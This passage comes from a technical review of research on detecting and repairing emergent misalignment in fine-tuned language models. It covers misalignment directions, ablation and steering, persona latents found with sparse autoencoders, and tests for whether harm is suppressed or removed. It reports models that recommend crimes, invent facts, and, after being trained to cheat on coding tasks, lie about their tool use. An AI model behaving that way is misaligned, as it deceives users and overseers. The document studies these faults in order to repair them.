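Misalignment rose in all six runs. Random directions of equal size lowered it or left it about the same, so the rise is specific to the misalignment direction and not a result of disturbing training in general.

Their explanation is that training compensates for the steering. Suppose that giving bad medical advice requires a component of 2 along $v$. If the researchers subtract $3v$ at every step, the weights must learn to produce a component of 5 to end up with 2. When the steering is removed, the component is 5 instead of 2, so the model is more misaligned than if it had been trained without steering.

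The same reasoning suggests adding the direction during training instead. If researchers add $3v$, the weights only need to produce −1, and removing the steering after training leaves the model less misaligned. Chen and colleagues recommend this method, called preventative steering, to stop a model from acquiring unwanted traits. It may have side effects on safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested it on three models using directions for sycophancy and hallucination. They found that it changed how the models refused requests, and that the size of the change depended on the trait.

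Ablation during training creates no such pressure, either to increase or to decrease the component, because the component is zero after the ablated layers whatever the earlier layers write. Drake and Eberstadt tested this with LoRA on insecure code, again removing the intervention before evaluation. Over three runs, misaligned answers averaged 5.1% with no intervention, 1.2% after ablating the misalignment direction and 5.0% after ablating a random one. The model still learned to write insecure code.

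They conclude from the two experiments that removing the direction helps when it is a shortcut, as with insecure code, but can backfire when it is part of a solution spread through the model, as with bad medical advice. The experiments don't establish this, because they used different operations as well as different training data and fine-tuning methods. Nadaf stresses that projecting a direction out is a different operation from steering away from it. In Nadaf's own experiment, projection prevented misalignment in a model trained on openly bad advice. So there is good evidence against steering away from the direction during training, but that evidence barely applies to ablating the direction.

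### What a halving means

Ablation may leave half of the misalignment because the estimated direction is inaccurate. Let $u$ be the direction that really drives the behaviour and $c$ its cosine similarity with the estimate $v$. An activation with component $a$ along $u$ and nothing else becomes $a(u - cv)$ after ablation, so its component along $u$ falls only to

$$a\,(1 - c^2)$$

With $c = 0.98$, about 4% of the component survives. With $c = 0.7$, about half does. (The misalignment rate need not fall in the same proportion, since it counts answers below a cut-off.)

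Random error is probably not the main problem. When Drake and Eberstadt split the answers in half and estimated a direction from each half, the reliability was about 0.98. But a larger sample does not correct a systematic error. If misaligned answers consistently differ in style, both halves will give the same mixture of misalignment and style. If those two parts are equal in size and at right angles, the mixture has a cosine of 0.71 with the misalignment part. Ablating the mixture would then leave half of the misalignment part in place and remove half of the style part.

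The misalignment direction also varies between training runs. Models trained on the same insecure code with different random seeds had directions with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Each direction may be right for its own model, but projecting it out of a model trained with a different seed will probably repair that model less well.

The misalignment may also reach the output by other routes. Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest components of the medical model's weight update. Misalignment returned gradually as they kept more components, which suggests that the harmful change is spread over many of them. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* similarly found that steering vectors caused more misalignment as more of their dimensions were kept, although a few dimensions accounted for most of the effect. If several directions contribute, removing one will not fully remove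 the misalignment.

Alternatively, the intervention may be too weak. When ablation covers only a band of layers, later layers can restore the component. Ablating at every layer lowered the misalignment rate, but the result is hard to interpret because coherence fell too. Nadaf removed about a third of the misalignment by ablating a small set of directions from a finished model, and faced the same ambiguity.

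Further measurements could help separate these explanations. If the component along $v$ grows back after the ablated layers, the intervention was too weak. If it stays near zero while the model still misbehaves, researchers could estimate a new direction from the remaining misaligned answers and ablate that too. If misalignment then fell much further while coherence held steady, and ablating an extra random direction instead had no similar effect, this would show that the first direction had missed part of the harm. This result alone would not show whether the first estimate was poor or the model had a second route to misaligned behavior.

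## Whether different harmful fine-tunes share a direction

Tests in 2026 found that misalignment directions carry over between some harmful fine-tunes, but mainly between models with the same starting point and similar training data. A 2025 paper had given good reason to hope that all harmful fine-tunes shared one direction. If they did, one laboratory could estimate and publish it, and others could project it out of their damaged models without the work of estimating it from those models' own answers.

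### The convergence claim

Anna Soligo and colleagues claimed in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that different harmful fine-tunes share a direction. They trained several models on different bad data and estimated a direction for each, using the usual difference of averages. According to Nadaf, the cosine similarity between any two of these directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers. This is very strong agreement, because two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero.

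Ablating one of these directions at every layer cut the misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25% in the model it came from. It also removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two models trained on other data. These reductions are much larger than the halving Drake and Eberstadt got by ablating a model's own direction. One possible reason is that Soligo's team took the direction from a model fine-tuned with rank-1 LoRA. Such an update can change each matrix's output along only one direction, which may make the harm unusually easy to remove.

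All of these models were LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf later examined three released fine-tunes of the same model, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a sharing score of 0.90 against 0.11 for random LoRA updates. This supports the 2025 result but doesn't extend it to other models or other kinds of data.

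### The same content in a different format

In August 2026, Li and colleagues tested the claim on Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with a wider range of training data. The data included a set of harmless but unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the conversational datasets as code. In one example, the user asks for a function that returns a favourite kind of music, and the function returns out-of-tune recorder solos.

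| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | medical advice, medical advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
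| Qwen | medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

Fine-tuning on dangerous medical advice and fine-tuning on odd musical tastes produced nearly the same direction when both datasets were conversations. Rewriting the same musical tastes as code removed this similarity. The format of the training data therefore seems to affect the direction at least as much as its harmfulness does.

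Part of the disagreement may come from the format of the models' answers. Drake and Eberstadt found that models trained on code, secure or insecure, often answer ordinary questions in code. If misaligned and aligned answers contain different amounts of code, the estimated direction will partly reflect that difference, and its cosine similarity with a direction from a conversational model will be low even if the underlying misalignment is similar.

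Ablating the Olmo medical model's own direction had cut its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. More worryingly, when a repair test ablated the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model, they rose to 15.28%.

Two directions with a cosine of −0.04 are almost at right angles, so removing one should leave the other nearly untouched, and the misalignment rate should have stayed near 4.48%. One possible explanation is that ablation sets a component to zero even when its normal value is well below zero. If ordinary answers have a component of −5 along the insecure-code direction, ablation has the same effect as adding 5, which pushes the model towards misalignment. Another is that the medical model is easily disturbed, and ablating many unrelated directions would have had the same effect. Including a random direction in Li and colleagues' comparison would have helped to distinguish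 these explanations. In Drake and Eberstadt's Qwen model, ablating the insecure-code direction merely failed to help.

### Misalignment that spreads by similarity

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data, and that a model doesn't acquire a general evil character. On their account, a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that the original model already represented as similar to the training prompts. They measured the distance of a prompt $p$ from the training data as

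$$d(p) = 1 - \cos(h_p,\, \mu_{\text{train}})$$

where $h_p$ is the original model's activation at the last token of the prompt and $\mu_{\text{train}}$ is the average of the same activation over the training prompts. Both come from the model before fine-tuning, so the distance can't reflect anything that fine-tuning did.

The test used 822 real user prompts that left room for a harmful answer, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for evil. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and its answer's evil score averaged −0.73, compared with only −0.07 in the original models.

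The relationship is probably weaker than −0.73 for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out noise. They also used the layer with the strongest correlation for each model. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, were also closer to the training data. But open-endedness did not explain the correlation for insecure code.

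*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also supports the general idea. The researchers could use a model's activations on the prompts before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterward. They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations on training and test prompts in moderately to highly similar ways.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built bad training data for every combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They then trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one combination at a time. Misalignment spread easily to other topics but less easily to other tasks. For example, a model trained on bad tutoring in one topic also tutored badly in the others, but was less misaligned when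 asked for a summary.

This helps explain why the 2025 result looked general. Medical, financial and sports advice differ only in topic, though they seem very different to a person. All three train the model to advise someone on what to do. Writing code is a different task, so agreement between the advice models was weak evidence about code.

It is fairly intuitive that similar data would produce similar directions. If fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix, it changes the matrix's output for an input $h$ by $\Delta W h$, so similar inputs get similar changes. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to explain a related kind of damage. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained on appropriate advice, such as telling researchers to keep and share their data. The models then gave similar advice about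 private user data, and misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard emergent misalignment questions.

Bakman and colleagues estimated directions for three such faults, in privacy, gender equality and physical safety. Adding a fault's direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, but the three directions were nearly at right angles to one another. The damage stays narrow and the training data is good, so this is not emergent misalignment, but it does show that one stored direction could not repair every fine-tune that makes a model harmful.

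### How much of the agreement is specific to misalignment?

A high cosine can exaggerate what two models share. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and any two averages may differ mostly along those directions. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 4 along one axis and 1 along another. The directions (4, 1) and (4, −1) have a cosine of 0.88. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, a rescaling called whitening, turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of zero. The original similarity came entirely from the axis along which activations vary more.

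When Drake and Eberstadt whitened the directions from four training sets in Qwen2.5-32B, most of the agreement disappeared. The overlap between the directions for financial and sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04. After whitening, the medical advice direction overlapped with the financial one by 0.12 and the sports one by 0.10. These overlaps are far below the 0.75 or more between training runs on the same insecure code. All six overlaps between training sets were above the level for a direction unrelated to misalignment, but five were very small.

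The largest overlap, 0.27, was between medical advice and insecure code. This fits poorly with the explanation based on format, under which medical advice should overlap more with financial advice. The two studies are hard to compare because Li and colleagues did not whiten their directions. Drake and Eberstadt also took the code direction from a LoRA model and the other three from fully fine-tuned ones. They argue that this difference can't explain the pattern, because it should have made the code direction the least similar to the others.

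The training method may matter more for Li and colleagues' results, because they fully fine-tuned the 12 models in their main analysis. Drake and Eberstadt's results for insecure code depended heavily on the method, so a LoRA model trained on insecure code might have a direction closer to the medical direction than Li and colleagues found.

The unwhitened cosine still matters for repair because ablation acts on the unwhitened activations. Under the $1 - c^2$ rule for an inaccurate direction, ablation leaves about 41% of the component in place at a cosine of 0.77 and about two-thirds at 0.57. The whitened cosine is a reason for caution about what ablation removes. If most of the overlap is ordinary variation, ablating it may remove little of the misalignment and disturb other behaviour.

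### Shared attention heads

Two models could have similar directions but produce them with different components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, from October 2026, examines this in three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. For each attention head, the researchers copied its output from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the misalignment direction at layer 23.

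They ranked 368 heads this way in each model, and three of the top five were the same in all three models. If each top five were chosen at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be below one in a thousand. But some heads may have a large influence on layer 23 whatever the training data. They did not rank the heads in the study's model trained on good medical advice, so some of the shared heads might be ones that any fine-tuning of this model changes.

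The researchers then did the reverse. While each misaligned model generated text, they replaced the outputs of its own top five heads with those of the original model. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers:

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
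| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In all three models, replacing the selected heads produced a larger drop than replacing any random set. The number of coherent answers also rose a little, so garbled text doesn't explain the drop. The result for medical advice is much less certain than the other two, since replacing random heads achieved about a third of the reduction. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, so the advantage over random heads in the medical model could be anywhere from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points.

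The three shared heads were partly interchangeable between misaligned models. The researchers moved the heads' outputs from one model to another and measured the recipient's preference for a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one. On a scale where 1 is the effect of the recipient's own heads, the averages ranged from 0.59 to 1.19.

This is good evidence of sharing between advice models, but the intervention is not yet a convenient repair because the original model has to run alongside the damaged one to supply the replacement outputs. Those outputs also depend on the original model's earlier layers, so using them undoes some effects of fine-tuning on those layers too. Restoring only the weights of the five selected heads might therefore achieve less.

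### Moving a direction between model families

A direction from one model family can't be used directly in another, because the activations have different sizes and their coordinates have unrelated meanings. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tried translating directions between four small models (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral, with 1 to 3 billion parameters), all trained on insecure code. Syed ran the same 115 prompts through a source and a target model, and fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the target's activations from the source's:

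$$\min_W\; \|X_{\text{target}} - X_{\text{source}} W\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

Each row of $X$ holds one prompt's activation, and the second term keeps the entries of $W$ small. The translated direction is $v_{\text{source}} W$.

Syed steered the models away from the direction at the last token of the prompt. Within a model, this reduced the number of answers containing code or similar material from 83 to 32 of 115 in Llama and from 70 to 32 in Qwen. Random directions and directions at right angles to the real one had little effect in Qwen, Llama and Ministral. In Gemma, one random direction worked too well for the result to be clear.

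Translated directions reduced the count in six of the 12 pairings, sometimes by as much as the model's own direction. Qwen's direction, for instance, cut Llama's count from 79 to 33. But all six failed at least one control, and a random direction of the same size always achieved at least half the reduction, so the translation had not isolated anything specific to the fault. Apparently, a large enough push in any of many directions can stop a small model from writing unwanted code. The matrix also has millions of entries, and 115 prompts are very few for estimating them.

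The study provides little evidence about harmful advice, because it counted answers containing code rather than misaligned answers. A model that answered a question about friendship with a harmless Python function would count as faulty. The controls are still useful, since without them the six successful pairings would have looked like proof of a universal direction.

### What an owner could reuse

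Most of the strong evidence that harmful fine-tunes share a direction comes from models with the same original weights and conversational training data. Orgad's team pruned weights to prevent emergent misalignment, and this also worked across subjects, but all three subjects were kinds of advice. An owner who knows that a model was fine-tuned on bad financial advice could reasonably try ablating a direction found in a copy of the same original model trained on bad medical advice. The evidence gives much less reason to try this on a model trained on code, and almost none to try it on a different model family.

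The original model may still contain something common to all these cases. Nadaf contrasted reckless and careful speakers in a model before fine-tuning and got a small set of directions for each of four domains, one of which was code. Every pair of sets, including the pairs with code, overlapped by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random sets. So a model can represent recklessness similarly in medicine and in programming, even if fine-tuning on insecure code doesn't always use that representation.

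A useful next experiment would be to fine-tune four copies of one original model, one for each combination of dataset (medical advice or insecure code) and method (LoRA or full fine-tuning). Researchers could then ablate each model's direction in the other three, with random directions for comparison. If ablating each LoRA model's direction repaired the other LoRA model, but the same test failed for the fully fine-tuned pair, the training method would explain much of the disagreement. If it failed for both pairs, format would be the more likely cause.

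Until then, the safest choice is to estimate the direction from the damaged model itself. This is hardest when the damage is mild. Drake and Eberstadt used between 38 and 177 misaligned answers for each training set, and one of their models gave too few to estimate a direction. At a misalignment rate of 0.3%, collecting 38 misaligned answers would take more than 12,000 samples. A stored direction would be most useful then, but the owner should test it against random directions before relying on it, since the wrong direction more than tripled the misalignment in Olmo.

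## Finding and suppressing misaligned-persona latents with sparse autoencoders

A misalignment direction estimated from a model's own answers can mix malice with bluntness, subject matter or format. A sparse autoencoder avoids some of this mixing because it splits activations into many directions before researchers look for harmful ones. Researchers can then read the texts that activate a direction to see what it represents. In 2025 OpenAI used this method on GPT-4o and found several directions that could switch emergent misalignment on and, to varying degrees, off. The team did this by steering the model while it ran, without deleting any weights.

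### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to copy activations using only a few units at a time. Its units are called latents, and each has its own direction $d_i$ in activation space. For an activation $h$, the network computes a strength $z_i$ for every latent, sets all but the largest few to zero, and rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

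where $b$ is a constant vector. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible.

Suppose there are three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and $b$ is zero. The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but also 5 times the third. If only one latent may be active, only the third can reproduce the activation exactly. Limiting the number of active latents therefore favours directions that match common patterns in the data, and people can often name these patterns.

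Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on residual-stream activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of text. It has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on any one token. They chose the base model, which had no chat or safety training, because they suspected that the representations behind emergent misalignment form during pre-training. They applied the autoencoder unchanged to the fine-tuned models. A fixed autoencoder can show which existing latents became more or less active, but it has no latent for a direction that fine-tuning created.

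### The search through GPT-4o

The team started with nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong answers in subjects such as health and law. The search had four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 open-ended prompts, and average each latent's activity over all tokens.
2. Rank the latents by how much their activity rose, averaged over the nine models, and keep the top 1,000.
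3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength, and keep the 40 that produce the most misalignment.
4. Try a range of strengths for each of the 40, use the highest that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten latents that control misalignment most strongly.

The team steered at every token in the middle layer and measured strength relative to the typical length of an activation. In step 3, they used a strength of 0.4, so the added vector was 40% as long as a typical activation.

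The steering steps matter because a latent's activation can increase without causing misalignment. Latents are numbered by their rank in step 2, and the highest-ranked latent in the final ten is #10, so the nine with larger increases were all excluded.

| Latent | Texts that activate it | Misaligned answers when added to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | toxic speech, dysfunctional relationships | 57% |
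| #89, sarcastic advice | satire recommending reckless schemes | 43% |
| #31, sarcasm and satire | sarcasm in reported speech | 38% |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | sarcastic fan fiction, comic dialogue | 23% |
| #340, "what not to do" | the opposite of common sense | 15% |
| #274, conflict in fiction | fan fiction | 9% |
| #401, fiction and narration | mixed genres | 8% |
| #249, understatement | played-down events in stories | 7% |
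| #269, scathing review | snarky reviews | 6% |
| #573, first-person narrative | reflective prose | 6% |

On the same test, the original GPT-4o scored 0%, the insecure-code model scored 20%, and models trained on bad advice scored 56 to 71%. Adding the toxic persona latent alone therefore produced about as much misalignment as fine-tuning on bad advice, while the bottom five latents had only weak effects.

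The name "toxic persona" comes from the texts that activate the latent most. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives examples including wartime German airmen joking about shooting at crowds, a scheming character in fan fiction, and a man boasting about a system for seducing women. In chat data, the latent is most active on jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play a character without rules. Wang's team also found that when reasoning models were rewarded for bad answers, their written reasoning sometimes included references to a "bad boy persona". This supports the persona interpretation without relying on the autoencoder.

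### Steering away is not deletion

To suppress misalignment, the team subtracted a latent's direction from the misaligned models' activations, again keeping incoherence at or below 10%. All ten latents could reduce misalignment this way. OpenAI reports that subtracting the toxic persona latent almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. However, the insecure-code model was much less misaligned to begin with.

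Switching a latent off would be a different operation:

$$h' = h - z_i\, d_i$$

This removes only what the latent contributes to a given token, so it changes nothing when the latent is inactive. Steering can instead push the model past its original state, towards the opposite of a toxic persona. OpenAI calls steering with a single vector a "blunt instrument" and notes that strengths high enough to cause misalignment sometimes made answers incoherent or cut them short.

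An owner could make the subtraction permanent by storing it as a constant added at that layer. But the weights that fine-tuning changed would still produce the activity that the constant offsets.

### The latent as a warning sign

The toxic persona latent may be more useful for detecting misalignment than for repairing it. The increase in its activation after fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all nine subjects. A single prompt could be enough to tell the two groups apart.

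Wang's team also trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. When only 5% of the data was bad, the latent became more active even though the models' answers to the usual test questions showed no misalignment, so a developer could use it to flag a suspicious dataset. The method does not depend entirely on having the right test questions, because the latents most relevant to misalignment also ranked high when the team measured activity on the training prompts.

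Adding the latent's direction to the original model lowered the training loss on every set of wrong advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. This suggests that the latent rises during fine-tuning on bad advice because activating it directly reduces the loss. This resembles the shortcut that Drake and Eberstadt proposed for insecure code, though in their Qwen model the misalignment direction also made secure code more likely.

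The perfect separation applies to synthetic datasets that the team made in similar ways. Some human-written datasets also made GPT-4o mildly misaligned and quite incoherent, but the toxic persona latent was not very active in those models. The team thinks this was a different effect. If so, a monitor that tracked only this latent would miss it.

### One culprit or several?

The toxic persona latent may not be the only cause of emergent misalignment, so a repair may need more than one target. The ten latents are fairly distinct, and the largest cosine similarity between the toxic persona direction and any of the other nine is 0.20. By the $1 - c^2$ rule, projecting out the toxic persona direction would leave at least 96% of a component along any of the others.

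The latents also cause different kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives the percentage of bad answers on several tests, first for the original GPT-4o steered with one latent, then for three fine-tuned models without steering:

| Misbehaviour | Toxic persona | Sarcasm and satire | Scathing review | Trained on wrong maths | Trained on wrong health advice | Trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
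| Recommends illegal acts | 54 | 43 | 10 | 95 | 96 | 14 |
| Invents facts | 16 | 81 | 30 | 98 | 100 | 68 |
| Gives wrong answers | 0 | 22 | 4 | 89 | 84 | 12 |
| Ranks job applicants wrongly | 0 | 20 | 77 | 67 | 0 | 0 |

The maths and health models are the ones trained on obviously wrong answers. The toxic persona latent often makes the model recommend crimes, but it causes no wrong answers on the factual questions and only occasionally makes the model invent facts. The scathing review latent barely affects the main misalignment score, yet it makes the model misjudge most job applicants. No single latent produces the same pattern of behaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

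The mixture of latents that fine-tuning activates depends on the training data, which is evidence against a single cause because one shared vector would not produce different mixtures. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the two latents for satire and for sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement latent. Insecure code produced the most unusual mixture. The number of latents doesn't by itself rule out a single cause, since the autoencoder would have to use several latents to describe even one vector added to every activation.

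Other kinds of misbehaviour involve different latents. When trained to cheat on programming tasks, GPT-4o became more deceptive but not broadly malicious. The latents that reproduced this behaviour most strongly included one for deception and one for descriptions of crimes. The toxic persona latent was more active in this model than in the comparison models, but adding it did not make the model lie more about its use of tools.

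Wang and colleagues point out that their search was relatively easy. They already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, had prompts that reliably produced it, and had a grader that could detect it. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the misaligned persona was probably one of the largest changes to the model. After long training on varied data, the harmful change might be hard to pick out among thousands of harmless ones, and an autoencoder trained on the original model might not describe the fine-tuned one well.

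### Choosing latents by their contribution to bad answers

Ranking latents by their rise in activity finds what changed, which may not be what causes the bad answers. It also requires two closely related models, one with the fault and one without. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked latents using only the faulty model. For a given answer, each latent's score at a token of the prompt is

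$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer with respect to $a$. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the component along $d_i$ were set to its average. B-TAP uses the same linear approximation for weights.

Suppose the component is 3, its average is 1, and the gradient along the direction is −0.05. The score is 0.1, so resetting the component to its average would make the answer about 10% less likely. A latent whose component is already at its average scores zero, even if increasing it could strongly influence the answer.

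Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information. Each pair had one bad and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. To focus on the bad behavior, they took the difference between each latent's scores on the two answers. Of the top 100 latents by this difference, more could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than of the top 100 by increase in activity, and their average effect was larger. The comparison also included the usual range for random latents, which OpenAI's first study did not report. The new score also worked better on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't.

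The same latent came first in both cases. It was also the strongest at producing either fault in a healthy model, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative" because steering with it makes the model's writing aggressive and extreme. Suppressing it might help repair both faults, but could also affect legitimate writing about politics, because the web texts that activated it most were heated political arguments.

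### Latents that fall during bad training

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, examines the latents at the other end of the ranking, which became less active after training on bad advice. Many of these relate to answering questions and giving sensible advice. The latent whose activity fell most, which the post calls the "assistant persona", is most active on the marker that opens each of the model's turns in a conversation.

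Adding this latent back brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. No other latent in the study did as well, and the others that restored alignment all made answers less coherent. Subtracting many of these latents from the original model had only a limited effect on its alignment. The post concludes that these latents protect against misalignment, while the toxic and sarcastic personas actively cause it.

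This is the best repair result in the GPT-4o work, and it comes from adding a vector without removing anything. The vector probably overrides the harmful persona with the tone of a helpful assistant, leaving the changes made by fine-tuning in place. The result is also another reason to doubt that suppressing one bad latent would restore the original model, since fine-tuning had weakened good latents too.

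### Replication on open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), using publicly available autoencoders on four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each model with LoRA on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a copy trained on good advice in the same subject, so that changes caused by the subject alone would cancel out. They read descriptions of the latents that had shifted most and picked 25 to 39 plausible candidates per model. Of these 126 candidates, 25 made an aligned model misaligned when added.

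The table shows what happened when they subtracted some of these 25 from misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers, then the percentage of incoherent ones:

| Latent subtracted | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama:** none | 22.9 / 7.5 | 23.8 / 11.3 | 27.1 / 17.9 |
| Propagandistic praise | 2.9 / 5.4 | 2.1 / 8.8 | 8.3 / 22.9 |
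| Abusive control language | 6.7 / 6.3 | 10.8 / 7.1 | 14.6 / 18.3 |
| "DAN" jailbreak persona | 9.6 / 13.8 | 19.6 / 7.5 | 23.8 / 26.3 |
| **Gemma 2:** none | 27.5 / 7.1 | 16.7 / 12.9 | 18.8 / 15.4 |
| Megalomaniacal declarations | 0.4 / 5.8 | 0.4 / 13.3 | 0.8 / 13.3 |
| Prescriptive gender morality | 11.7 / 13.3 | 14.6 / 17.1 | 9.6 / 15.4 |
| Deceptive entrapment | 28.3 / 9.6 | 14.2 / 11.7 | 15.4 / 16.3 |

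The best result was in the medical version of Gemma 2, where subtracting one latent reduced misaligned answers from 66 in 240 to one, with no loss of coherence. The reported misalignment rates are biased slightly low, because Vetter's team tried several strengths and reported the lowest rate that kept incoherence acceptable. Each rate is also based on only eight questions. Still, selection and chance can't plausibly explain such a large fall in all three versions of the model.

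How much misalignment a latent caused when added to a model did not reliably predict how much subtracting it would reduce misalignment. The first two Gemma 2 latents in the table each produced about 35% misaligned answers when added to an aligned model, but subtracting the second was much less effective than subtracting the first. In Gemma 3 27B, the largest model, adding a "harmful jailbreak persona" latent much like OpenAI's toxic persona produced 62.1% misaligned answers, but subtracting it from the legal version lowered misalignment only from 25.4% to 16.3%. Adding a latent for science-fiction scenarios about AI produced only 4.4% misaligned answers, yet subtracting it from the legal version lowered misalignment to 8.8%.

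Vetter and colleagues conclude that how strongly a latent causes misalignment in a healthy model doesn't predict how well it can be used to repair a damaged one. Their medical results support this for Gemma 3, where the rank correlation between the two effects is about −0.2 across nine latents. In Gemma 2 the correlation is 0.75 across seven latents, so the latents that caused more misalignment also tended to be better for repair. Drake and Eberstadt found a similar mismatch with a direction built from evil and ethical instructions, which caused misalignment in a healthy model but did not repair a damaged one.

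The team reported a random control for adding latents but not for subtracting them, which is the operation that matters for repair. In the three smaller models, they added 50 random latents from among those that had shifted most, and these almost never caused misalignment. The deceptive entrapment latent is a rough substitute for the missing subtraction control. Subtracting it left the medical version of Gemma 2 as misaligned as before, so subtracting a latent does not always reduce misalignment.

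Restoring latents whose activation had fallen also reduced misalignment, as it had in GPT-4o. Adding back a latent for statements about the assistant's role cut the medical Llama's misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%, and adding back one for polite expressions of uncertainty cut the medical Gemma 2's from 27.5% to 1.3%.

Another experiment suggests that a more active latent isn't enough to make a model misaligned. The researchers found the web documents that most activated each of 23 latents and fine-tuned the models on them. The targeted latent became more active in 21 of the 23 cases. But when they tested such human-written documents for three of the latents, the models became incoherent much more than misaligned, even after the text was cleaned up. Synthetic conversations based on the same documents did cause some misalignment, up to 10.4% in Gemma 3. The result may depend on how much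 the latent's activity increases and whether training ties the persona to the assistant's own voice.

The owner of a damaged model therefore has to test each candidate latent on that model. Vetter's team needed 40 to 90 minutes to test one latent at one strength on the smaller models, and three to five hours on Gemma 3. Testing thirty candidates at five strengths would take at least 100 hours of computing even on a small model, and the owner would first need a suitable autoencoder. Brief retraining on good examples requires neither the autoencoder nor the long series of tests.

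## Whether the harm is removed or only suppressed

Subtracting one latent almost eliminated the misaligned answers of a Gemma 2 model fine-tuned on medical data, but it left the fine-tuned weights unchanged. Ordinary test questions can't show whether such a repair removed the harm or only suppressed it, because the misalignment rate is low either way. Telling the difference requires further tests, which researchers have hardly ever run on models repaired by excision.

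### Testing for suppression

A repair can reasonably be said to have removed the harm if the repaired model is no easier to make harmful than the original model was. Making the repaired model harmful again is weak evidence on its own that the harm was only suppressed, because anyone with enough access can make a safe model harmful too. For example, Nadaf made the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct misaligned just by adding a vector to its activations.

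| Test | Result that points to suppression |
|---|---|
| Put a cue from the harmful training data in the prompt | The repaired model misbehaves and the original does not |
| Add a small vector to the activations | The repaired model needs a smaller push than the original |
| Train further on harmless data | The repaired model becomes harmful again and the original stays safe |
| Train further on harmful data | The repaired model learns the harm faster than the original did |

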